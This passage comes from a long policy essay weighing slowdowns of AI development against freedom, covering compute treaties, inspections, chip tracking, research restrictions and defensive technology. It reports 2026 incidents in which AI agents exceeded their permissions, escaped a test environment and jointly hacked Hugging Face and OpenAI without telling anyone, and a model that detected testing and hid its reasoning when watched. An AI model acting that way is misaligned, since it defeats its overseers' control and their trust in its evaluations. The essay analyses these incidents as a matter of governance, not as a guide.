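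Gallup's result is the most useful of these because its question mentioned a drawback. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and people easily agree that something dangerous should wait until it is safe. None of the pollsters asked people whether they would accept inspections of data centres, limits on what researchers may publish, or a later cure for a disease their children might get. The results show broad support for slower development and stricter rules, but not how much freedom people would give up to get them. The polls also covered only Americans, although superintelligence would affect everyone.

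The main reply to the argument from self-government is that majorities can vote away other people's liberties. Mill warned in *On Liberty* against the tyranny of the majority, and a democracy that banned an unpopular religion would be less free even if 80 per cent of voters supported the ban. Inventors are especially vulnerable, since most people don't want a new thing until they have seen it work. Sick people may be vulnerable too, because a healthy majority might be willing to wait ten years for better medicine, while a man with motor neurone disease would die in that time.

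Mill's rule about harm to others helps separate good restrictions from bad ones. It allows a majority to stop a company from exposing everyone to a serious risk of death, but not to ban AI-written novels because it finds them tasteless. Most of the hard cases lie in between. For example, a majority might reasonably fear a technology that turns out to be harmless, and needlessly restrict its inventor's freedom. Lawmakers could reduce this loss by exempting narrow systems, such as those that search for new medicines. Grace thinks such systems might bring many of the medical benefits people hope for.

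A company, like a majority, can impose its choice on others. If one company builds a superintelligence, it decides for eight billion people, nearly all of whom had no vote. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Voters can repeal a ban they come to regret, but they may be unable to reverse a decision to build a superintelligence, which is a strong reason to ask for their consent first. That reason would be weaker if Barnett is right that the authority enforcing the ban might also become impossible to remove.

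### What the events of 2026 add

Since Barnett complained in 2023 that the case for an AI catastrophe was abstract, companies have disclosed several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. Texas Public Radio reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both found agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. In the worst incident, in July 2026, large numbers of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without telling any human.

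This attack was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down. The other was the growing use of AI to build better AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents that behaved this way could take lasting control of large computer networks and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

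His plan relies much more on persuasion and agreement than on force, and it involves no monitoring of what ordinary people do at home. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, though some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

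Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. China's foreign ministry accused the plan's supporters of fearmongering. Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. The same is true in Grace's game when the risk is large but not overwhelming.

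Some critics thought the plan threatened freedom at home. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* argues that people like Amodei want to become permanent gatekeepers with power over open-source developers and small companies. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, makes the milder objection that small companies can't absorb the cost of safety rules, according to Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A fixed cost does hurt a firm of ten people more than a firm of ten thousand, but a law could avoid this by applying only to companies that train the most powerful models. Dossier's worry is harder to answer, because today's leading companies would help write the standards that future rivals must meet.

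Not everyone thinks the incidents matter much for human survival. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Yascha Mounk asked Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, about the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped from a closed test environment to look online for answers. Kaplan thinks AI is already very capable, but he compares the chance that it will wipe out humanity to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow, and he blames science fiction for the fear. But the attack on Hugging Face actually happened, so science fiction can't explain it away.

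How much the attack should change someone's mind depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose that in 2023 she gave a 10 per cent chance to a future in which people permanently lose control of AI. If she thinks such an attack was three times as likely in that future as in one where people stay in control, she should now put the chance at 25 per cent. If she expected clumsy early agents to break rules in either future, she should hardly change her estimate. The agents were also trying to do well on a test, so the attack is weaker evidence of how agents behave when people ask them to book flights.

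The incidents answer part of Barnett's complaint, because people who worry about loss of control can now point to agents that cooperated in large numbers, went outside their limits and didn't tell anyone. As far as anyone has reported, those agents did not have lasting aims of their own or prevent people from shutting them down. People survived the attack and can correct what went wrong, as trial and error is supposed to allow. The incidents fall well short of the imminent catastrophe Barnett would need to see before accepting a global police state. They are much better evidence for outside evaluators and slower training, which would restrict freedom far less if the fear turned out to be wrong.

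## Proposals to manage AI risk without central control

Some people fear both that advanced AI may end in catastrophe and that any authority strong enough to rule that out would itself be dangerous, so they look for ways to reduce the risk without concentrating power. Toner is one of them, and she thinks critics of AI safety have misunderstood what they dislike about it. In her view, it is fairer to object that some safety advocates' policies, though by no means all, try to control the future centrally than to accuse the advocates of hating technology or being unable to tolerate risk. The advocates she knows try new gadgets early and like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff.

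For years, many advocates assumed that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, and ideally with only one. They reasoned that a handful of companies could more easily agree to stop if they came close to human-level AI without knowing how to control it, and that a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. Others wanted nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In 2023, some people pushed for licences to train the most capable models. Toner helped run two workshops that August on how licensing could work, and concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least at the time. She also distrusts the habit of asking people for their "theory of victory". In nearly every answer she has heard, a single project builds human-level AI first, and people work out later what should happen after it wins.

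People might use AI to seize power and keep it, AI systems might take over, or people might gradually stop steering their own affairs. Any of these would end dynamism in Toner's sense, because it needs human agency. Someone who cares about dynamism therefore has a reason to prevent an AI takeover, even if they have never thought much about safety. Toner does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone, but she thinks people would also fail if they prevented a takeover by giving one authority all the power.

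### Postrel's rules applied to AI

To find policies that avoid both failures, Toner turns to Postrel's account of the rules that suit a dynamic society. Such rules:

1. let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge;
2. apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways;
3. permit commitments that are credible, understandable, enduring and enforceable;
4. protect criticism, competition and feedback;
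5. provide a framework in which people can set up their own competing systems of more detailed rules.

Contract law, for example, applies to both shoes and software. Courts enforce it, and a trade association can write its own standard terms within it.

Toner thinks transparency fits well. If a law made AI companies publish their safety test results and report serious accidents, a hospital could read a company's reports and choose a different model, journalists could criticise the company, and everyone could see whether it had kept its promises. Toner doesn't claim that transparency satisfies the other two rules, and whether it does probably depends on how legislators write the law. A general duty to publish test results would apply to any model and let insurers decide which results they wanted to see, whereas a list of forty compulsory tests might be out of date within a year.

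Outside audits can make a company's commitments credible, and Toner suggests that they could also provide the competing systems of detailed rules. One auditor might specialise in medical uses and another in computer security. Audits can also inform customers, few of whom could examine a model themselves. But an audit becomes a licence if nobody may release a model without an auditor's approval. Competition among auditors can also lower standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

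Audits also need tests that work. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez also notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. An auditor could check that OpenAI followed this framework, but a promise that depends on what rivals do is not very durable.

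Anyone may download and change an open model. A clinic in Kenya can adapt one to Swahili without asking permission, and researchers can look for faults that its makers missed. Toner thinks this fits the rules on local knowledge and on criticism. People can also combine open models with other software and set their own rules for using them. But open models are hard to reconcile with the rule about commitments. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't recall the model, and it can't promise that the model will keep refusing to help with a crime, because anyone can retrain it. Toner would therefore make it somewhat harder to release the most advanced models openly. She calls this a narrow exception, but it covers the models that worry people most.

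Toner says she doesn't really have solutions, and she hopes others will find some. One of the more promising approaches she suggests is to develop technologies that protect people from other technologies, although she can't easily match this to any of Postrel's five rules.

### Making defence easier

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people while leaving power decentralised. He wrote the essay a month after Andreessen's manifesto and shares much of its enthusiasm. He thinks that delaying technology by even a decade would be very harmful, and that American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up.

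Buterin argues that freedom does better where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, and he thinks this helped it survive with a weak central government and frequent referendums. Mountains aren't enough on their own, since Afghanistan has them too. Inventions can also make defence easier. If people can get a vaccine quickly, the authorities have less reason to punish those who spread a disease. If computers are hard to break into, the police have less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers.

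For pandemics, he would speed up work on air filters, rapid tests, vaccines and far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs in the air. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. If cleaner air prevents seven in ten of those infections, each case leads to 0.9 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to identify the virus first or order people to stay at home. Cleaner air works only against diseases that spread through the air, and only if enough buildings have the equipment.

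For computers, he favours secure phones and browsers, and zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptography that lets you prove one fact without revealing others. For example, you could prove to a website that you are a French citizen without revealing who you are. To help people judge what they read, he recommends tools like Community Notes on the social network X, which favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve. He also wants ways to keep food, power and internet access going when supply chains fail, because he thinks such failures would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.

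A defensive technology can still serve an oppressor. A castle protected a feudal lord from his own peasants as well as from his rivals. In a follow-up post, Buterin (2025) said he wanted the Swiss kind of defence rather than the castle kind. *The Technology of Liberalism*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, explains the difference by distinguishing technologies that increase people's power over the world from those that protect each person's sphere of choice. Encryption is its best example of the second type, because a cheap phone can scramble a message that a supercomputer would need centuries to read. Solar panels and home batteries also help, because they make it harder to coerce a household by cutting off its electricity.

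The essay supports this with military history. Bronze was scarce, so a small armed elite could rule everybody else. Iron weapons were cheaper, and rulers who needed large armies had to share more power. The pattern is suggestive, though many other things changed over the same centuries. According to the essay, protective technologies can also backfire. A payment system that no government can block may help a family whose country has an unstable currency, but a scheming AI system could use it to bribe people. Enforcing people's rights also still requires some central power.

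The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose similar policies, but start from a less dramatic view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they argue that governments should aim for *resilience*, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They point out that a request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a thief, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. They also argue that nonproliferation can make society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

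In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds up knowledge and expertise, partly by making companies disclose more. The third includes early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They think these three groups would help whatever AI becomes. The fourth spreads AI and its regulation more widely, through open models and competing regulators. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

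Narayanan and Kapoor also object to some restrictions on principle. They think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that AI will escape control. This principle seriously constrains a government that wants to license research. But letting companies go ahead also relies on a controversial belief, that the danger is small, and people who reasonably reject that belief must bear the risk too.

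### If one failure is enough

These proposals allow for many small failures, which makes them risky if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each company that builds the most powerful AI has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of it, and the chances are independent. With three companies, the chance that at least one fails is about 6 per cent, and with twenty it is about 33 per cent. To make twenty as safe as three, openness and outside criticism would have to cut each company's risk to about 0.3 per cent, which is a lot to expect. If all the companies used the same methods and would fail for the same reason, however, twenty would be hardly more dangerous than three.

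Toner often meets this objection in the form of Bostrom's black ball. She replies that if black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway, and that people who focus on them pay too little attention to the harm their solutions would do if there are none. She also argues that many dangerous technologies may be dark grey, meaning that the harm they do depends on institutions and habits that people can improve. The last two replies are good reasons not to treat every worrying invention as a black ball. The first is unconvincing, because a danger that would probably kill everyone can still be worth reducing, and central control might reduce it.

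Buterin says that the defensive technologies he proposes could make the next century safer and freer but do not solve the problem of superintelligence. He doubts that many rival AI systems would keep one another in check, as some people hope, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. One program used to run more than 70 per cent of the network, and it took deliberate effort to bring that below 45 per cent. If an AI system could improve itself, the strongest might pull ahead too fast for anyone to restore the balance. Even if the balance held, he fears that people would live as the machines' pets.

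He proposes that people eventually merge with AI, first through devices that connect brains to computers and perhaps later by copying minds onto computers. This might let people keep up with superintelligence if the technology arrives in time. Carlsmith expects most biological ways of enhancing human intelligence to need more than a decade before they could help make AI safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reject the objection's premise. They call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked it to fetch them quickly would fail in small jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on. These arguments were more persuasive in April 2025 than they are now. Trial in small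 jobs protects people only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes rise, and Astra behaved differently when it detected that someone was watching. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also disputes their claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

Defence might also fall behind attack without any loss of control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer that this has happened before and that people coped. Programs that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. They helped defenders more than attackers because defenders knew their own systems better. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a time when fifteen-year-olds could bring down the biggest shopping sites, and they say AI may upset the balance again. A software company can fix a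 flaw in a day, but thousands of schools and hospitals must then install the repair, and many have no one responsible for doing so.

Even resilience may need some delay, since Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to a new model for a while could help defenders prepare. But they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so the head start would be short. They also see why governments neglect resilience. A president can restrict a company with one order, but securing every hospital takes money from legislators and coordination among agencies that often coordinate poorly.

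### Brakes for use when needed

In case defence isn't enough, Buterin proposed in January 2025 rules making people liable for damage their AI does and, if those proved too weak, a "soft pause" on computing. The pause is meant to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, Bitcoinist reported. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them keep running only if international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover all the machines or none, so the bodies couldn't shut down only their critics' computers.

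That design removes one temptation to abuse the system. But if all the bodies have to sign, any one of them could threaten to stop the world's largest computers unless it got its way. Buterin began by objecting that too many plans to save the world give a few people extreme power. His own fallback also gives a few people a lot of power, though only to stop the computers.

Buterin has since moved closer to supporting a slowdown in ordinary times. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 28 of which would limit building. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports that Buterin defended the movement behind them five days later. He argued that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. He added that people could use the delay to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks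 and disease, and that science would lose much less than a year for each year that AI slowed, because many other things hold research back. Better algorithms would limit the benefit of a slowdown as well as the harm, since a delay of two years or less is useful only if people spend it building defences.

Local votes are among the most decentralised forms of restraint, though a company that loses one can build in the next county. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, Buterin has also proposed that countries agree in advance on events that would trigger a temporary halt, such as a pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment or signs that people were losing control of AI. Development would continue as usual until one of these happened.

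In 2026, Carlsmith also called for "building the brakes" before anyone is sure they are needed. He argues that people who admit humanity might survive only by slowing down, but reject every way of doing so, are in effect planning to die in those cases. He would have developers show at each new stage that the next system is safe enough, and continue only if a neutral examiner agrees, rather than take one long pause in which researchers solve the problem for good. The examiner would not need to own powerful AI, just as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building any.

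By Toner's standards, Carlsmith's scheme is a licence, the kind of policy she hoped to avoid. Unlike a ban, it gives developers a way to get permission. If nobody can tell whether a system is safe, the scheme would make the company wait. Under Toner's proposals, an auditor could publish that finding, but the company could still release the system, as OpenAI did with Astra.

If the examiner demanded proof, the wait might be very long. Carlsmith therefore opposes standards as high as formal proof or near-universal agreement, and would adjust the standard as circumstances change. If secret projects were catching up, for example, the examiner might approve a system it would otherwise hold back. He also thinks restraint can concentrate power, give dictatorships an advantage and leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. These effects could be reasons to oppose a particular slowdown even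 when a significant risk of losing control remained. He wants safety research to continue throughout, partly because he doubts that restraint can last for decades.

The approval process is hardest to arrange between rival countries because an examiner can't judge a system without learning how it works. If an international panel included Chinese experts, the American government would expect the design of any American system the panel examined to reach Beijing, and perhaps a secret Chinese project. The two countries could share all their methods, but the one ahead would lose its lead. They could also stop development without any process for restarting it, which Carlsmith thinks would be a serious flaw, though possibly still worth it if the danger were extreme. He hopes that AI tools might one day check a system without revealing its secrets, but nobody has yet built a process that both governments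 would trust.

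## How much surveillance a slowdown would need

Anthropic can delay its own model without watching anyone, while Matthew Barnett fears that a ban lasting several decades would require a worldwide police state. Most proposals for a slowdown fall between these two cases. How oppressive one would be depends on whom the authorities would watch, how closely, and for how long.

The most detailed answers come from people who want strict controls. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and admit that governments do not yet want such a treaty. They list precedents for each article, but note that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure,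 not that it will work. A precedent also doesn't show that the measure does little harm to freedom.

### Reporting and inspection

The mildest measure is to make developers tell the government before they train a very large model. Regulators measure training in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer loses some commercial secrecy, but hardly anyone else is affected. By the middle of 2025, only 50 to 100 models in the world had used more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so even a limit ten times lower would have affected at most a hundred developers.

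The draft treaty goes much further. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup>, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to hand over its code, give officials access to its data, and wait for approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in roughly a week. The rule would therefore apply to university departments and small firms, which would lose the freedom to try an idea without asking permission. Smaller runs would need no approval, and officials could exempt uses they considered safe, such as medical technology.

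Training data can include medical records and bank details. Scher and colleagues would supervise inspectors who view such data, log what they open, and forbid them to take copies away. These safeguards are sensible, but a patient might still object to a foreign official seeing her scans at all.

The treaty would also put inspectors in data centres. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a facility the government has declared, where inspectors could continuously check what the chips were doing. They might install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity and heat, or rerun a job to see whether the operator had described it truthfully. Other industries already accept inspection of this kind. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is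 present. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites.

However, unlike a slaughterhouse, a data centre may hold private material from people who never go near it, such as a law firm's letters or a teenager's questions about her health. Those people have an interest in what inspectors can read. The draft allows less intrusive inspection at sites that matter to national security, but it makes no special provision for newspapers or opposition parties.

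Inspectors may not need to read any data if they only want to prevent the training of new models. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could require slower connections between chips, which would let people use existing models but not train large new ones. This would protect privacy but give people less freedom in how they use their chips. For example, a scientist whose simulations need fast connections would have to ask for an exception.

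*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building some limits into the chips themselves. Its "Compute Pause Button" could include a cap on the number of operations, or a licence that the chips need to keep working. Such chips might reduce the need for inspectors, but they aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. A pause that began soon would therefore depend mostly on in-person inspections.

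Privacy would suffer much more if inspectors also had to check what existing models were being used for. Scher and colleagues mostly leave this out, because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warn that if developers train models that can substantially automate AI research, governments will have to control the use of those models, which would take more invasive measures. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI systems were already helping to build their successors. If they now help enough to matter, inspectors would need to know whether a model was improving another model or correcting a student's essay, which may be hard to tell without seeing the request. Many AI companies already check whether users are asking for help with biological weapons. If governments could see the same requests, they would learn a great deal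 about their citizens. So a pause that governments could have enforced in 2025 by watching for new training runs might now require them to monitor users too.

### Tracking chips and limiting who may own them

Tracking chips from the factory is less intrusive, since the authorities watch objects instead of people. The industry is also unusually concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Officials can easily tell an AI chip from the chip in a phone. Under the treaty, governments would keep registers of the larger groups of AI chips and update the registers at least every 90 days, and anyone moving AI chips would have to give an international body 14 days' notice. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require sellers to check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money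 laundering.

These rules restrict the freedom to trade without permission. A small cloud company might wait two weeks for a delivery, or lose a customer whose identity it couldn't confirm. But most people never buy an AI chip. The rules also have close precedents in American export controls and in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict sales of nuclear technology.

A limit on ownership goes further because it applies to chips people already have. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. Owners could keep legal title to their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, or sell them to the government. Very few individuals own that many chips, but universities and companies often do, and they could no longer run large calculations in private. The precedents for this limit are weaker, because Scher and colleagues mostly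 cite treaties on warships, missiles and chemical weapons, which, unlike chips, are not used for research such as studying proteins.

The smaller the groups of chips that a law covers, the harder the police must look for them. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city, and satellites can see the data centre. For smaller groups, Scher and colleagues suggest sales records, interviews with technicians, protection for whistleblowers, and sting operations in which officials pretend to buy or sell chips. These methods could lead to the same abuses as drug policing, such as searches of innocent people prompted by an informer's grudge.

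Scher and colleagues would limit searches by foreign inspectors. A country under suspicion would have to open the site in question within 24 hours, but inspectors could demand this of any one country at most twenty times a year. Each country's police would operate under its own laws, so the same treaty could be far more oppressive in China than in Norway. Scher and colleagues do not propose to register single chips, and they expect registering every group of sixteen or more to take about two years.

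### Restricting research

The treaty would also ban research on more efficient AI chips and on methods that would bring general-purpose AI much closer to superintelligence or make it dramatically cheaper to train. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing such research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal. A lecturer could explain how a program finds tumours in X-rays, but a student who discovered how to train a general model with a tenth of the usual compute would have to report it through a secure channel and keep it secret.

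Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. The authorities would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers worked, and place auditors in some organisations. A government could do this for 5,000 people without spying on the rest of the population. But a useful idea could also come from one of the 70,000, or from someone who has never been to a conference.

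Although this measure might affect fewer people than a search for small groups of chips, it restricts more important freedoms. Researchers would lose some freedom to speak, to pursue a question and to choose their work. Everyone else would lose some of the criticism that Popper thought a society needs to find its mistakes. If outsiders are not allowed to publish research on how dangerous methods work, they will struggle to show that officials have banned a harmless method.

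Besides nuclear secrecy, the main American precedent is a 1951 law that lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of such orders for patents related to cryptography. Until 1996, export rules also treated encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code counts as speech. Officials had restricted a technology that now makes people freer by protecting their card payments and private messages.

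There are also gentler ways to restrain research. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Scher and colleagues would start with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

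They recognise that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here because better methods would gradually make any control on chips ineffective. The faster methods improve, the sooner that would happen.

### How long before a rival catches up

Suppose the leading developer stops, and a rival with a share *s* of its compute carries on. Each year, methods improve so much that the same result takes *g* times less compute. If the rival starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and *g* is 3, its compute is worth 30 per cent of the leader's after one year and 90 per cent after two. It catches up after ln(1/*s*)/ln(*g*) years:

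| Yearly improvement in methods (*g*) | Rival with 10 per cent of the compute | Rival with 1 per cent of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

Scher and colleagues use the 3-fold figure, which is close to a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Carlsmith also relies on that estimate. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a *g* between about 1.8 and 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2-fold to 6-fold.

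The 6-fold figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers progress from models' test scores, release dates and training compute. But its estimates range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. For the models with the best methods at any given time, its central estimate is 9-fold, with a range from 3 to 40. The 16-fold rate falls within both ranges, but these estimates don't show that it is the most likely. On this evidence, a rival with a tenth of the compute might catch up in as little as seven months, or might never catch up.

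The formula also assumes the rival's compute stays the same. In recent years, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. If the rival could keep up that growth and methods improved 3-fold a year, it would close a tenfold gap in about ten months instead of two years. So controls on chips can delay the rival considerably even if they do nothing to slow research.

Methods don't improve at a steady rate either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, from an older type of network to the transformer, which today's language models use. A rival might therefore make little progress for years and then catch up suddenly.

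The same study found that new methods help much more at large scale. One earlier estimate puts the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the study suggests that very small models may have gained only about 20-fold. Rivals with little compute may therefore take longer to catch up than the formula predicts. However, the models in question were far smaller than any a government would need to control, so the finding is only weak evidence that a rival with a tenth or a hundredth of the leader's compute would be slower than predicted.

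A pause would itself slow the improvement of methods. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments on big computers, and companies pay thousands of people to do this because better models make money. A worldwide pause would remove much of the money and computing, so Carlsmith expects progress to slow. If methods improved at half the usual speed, so that a 3-fold gain took two years instead of one, the times in the table's first row would double to 4.2 and 8.4 years. But if AI systems can do much of the research, progress could speed up again.

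The slowing also depends on who stops. If only one company or country pauses, its rivals keep their money and computers, and *g* hardly changes. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years if America and China both stopped but did not make other countries stop. The rival would then only have reached the level where the leader stopped, and nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

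### When a pause starts to police ideas

The treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that the largest training runs have used. If training methods kept getting 3 times more efficient each year, then in about four years a legal run could produce a model as good as the ones those largest runs produced. If they got 6 times more efficient each year, it would take about two and a half years.

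Officials could respond by lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, using tests of how capable models are at a given amount of compute. But after those four years, the limit would have to fall to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week. If it kept falling, it would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think doing so would be wrong even if it were possible.

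Officials could instead try to stop methods from improving, which would require controlling research. A long pause therefore pushes officials towards either monitoring many people's computers or policing the ideas of a smaller number. A pause of a few years may not require either. This difference supports Barnett's claim that a ban must reach further as AI becomes cheaper.

Carlsmith reaches much the same conclusion. He thinks a large coalition of countries could control compute well enough to be reasonably confident that nobody would build potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. The coalition could plan to tighten its limits as AI methods improved. He doubts a pause could last for decades, because governments would find it hard to verify that nobody was improving those methods. To be highly confident of that, they would need surveillance he calls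 "much scarier" than monitoring compute, which he already finds somewhat scary.

He is more hopeful about enforcement within one country. Governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons, and a serious law deters most people even if the police don't know what every scientist is doing. Enforcement between rival countries is harder. The United States might be able to count China's data centres, but it would struggle to prove that no Chinese team was secretly working on better methods. Much of the pressure for surveillance would therefore come from governments that distrust one another. They could reduce it by accepting some uncertainty, but a government that believes a single secret project could kill everyone will be reluctant to accept much.

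David Schneider-Joseph disagrees with Carlsmith most strongly. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he argues that strict control of chips is draconian even if nobody censors research. He thinks it would intrude heavily on the privacy and freedom of "all people and industries", and he sees no meaningful precedent in the history of computing for a mechanism that would stop only the dangerous uses. If he is right, even a three-year pause could be oppressive.

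Whether he is right depends on what inspectors have to find out. If they only need to know whether thousands of chips are training a new model, they could learn much of this by limiting connection speeds and measuring electricity use, without reading anyone's correspondence. This is a cruder task than the one he failed to solve, since it means blocking harmless training too. His objection is much stronger if inspectors must judge how people use existing models, or if the limits fall far enough to cover small firms' computers. The treaty would also let officials switch chips off remotely, so they could pressure a business without reading any of its data.

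Scher and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith in the other direction and would restrict research from the start, because a breakthrough could come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold. With a similar discovery, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could do the equivalent of 72 per cent, and at 3-fold growth a year it would close the remaining gap in about four months. They hope the restrictions can stay narrow and enforcement can rely mostly on interviews and whistleblowers.

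This is a good reason not to treat the times in the table as guaranteed. But it justifies a research ban only if the danger is great enough to outweigh the immediate loss of free inquiry. Yudkowsky and Soares would certainly think it is. Someone who shares Belrose's estimate of a 1 or 2 per cent risk could reasonably prefer a pause that might fail early.

Supporters of the strictest measures also want the longest pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe their pause as temporary, but the draft treaty has no end date. Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett) and his co-authors on the treaty think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough. Barnett and Scher (2025) had already suggested in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it could take decades of research before anyone could safely lift a halt. They rated the danger that a halt would lock in something bad, such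 as a stable global dictatorship, as medium, the same as under today's light regulation.

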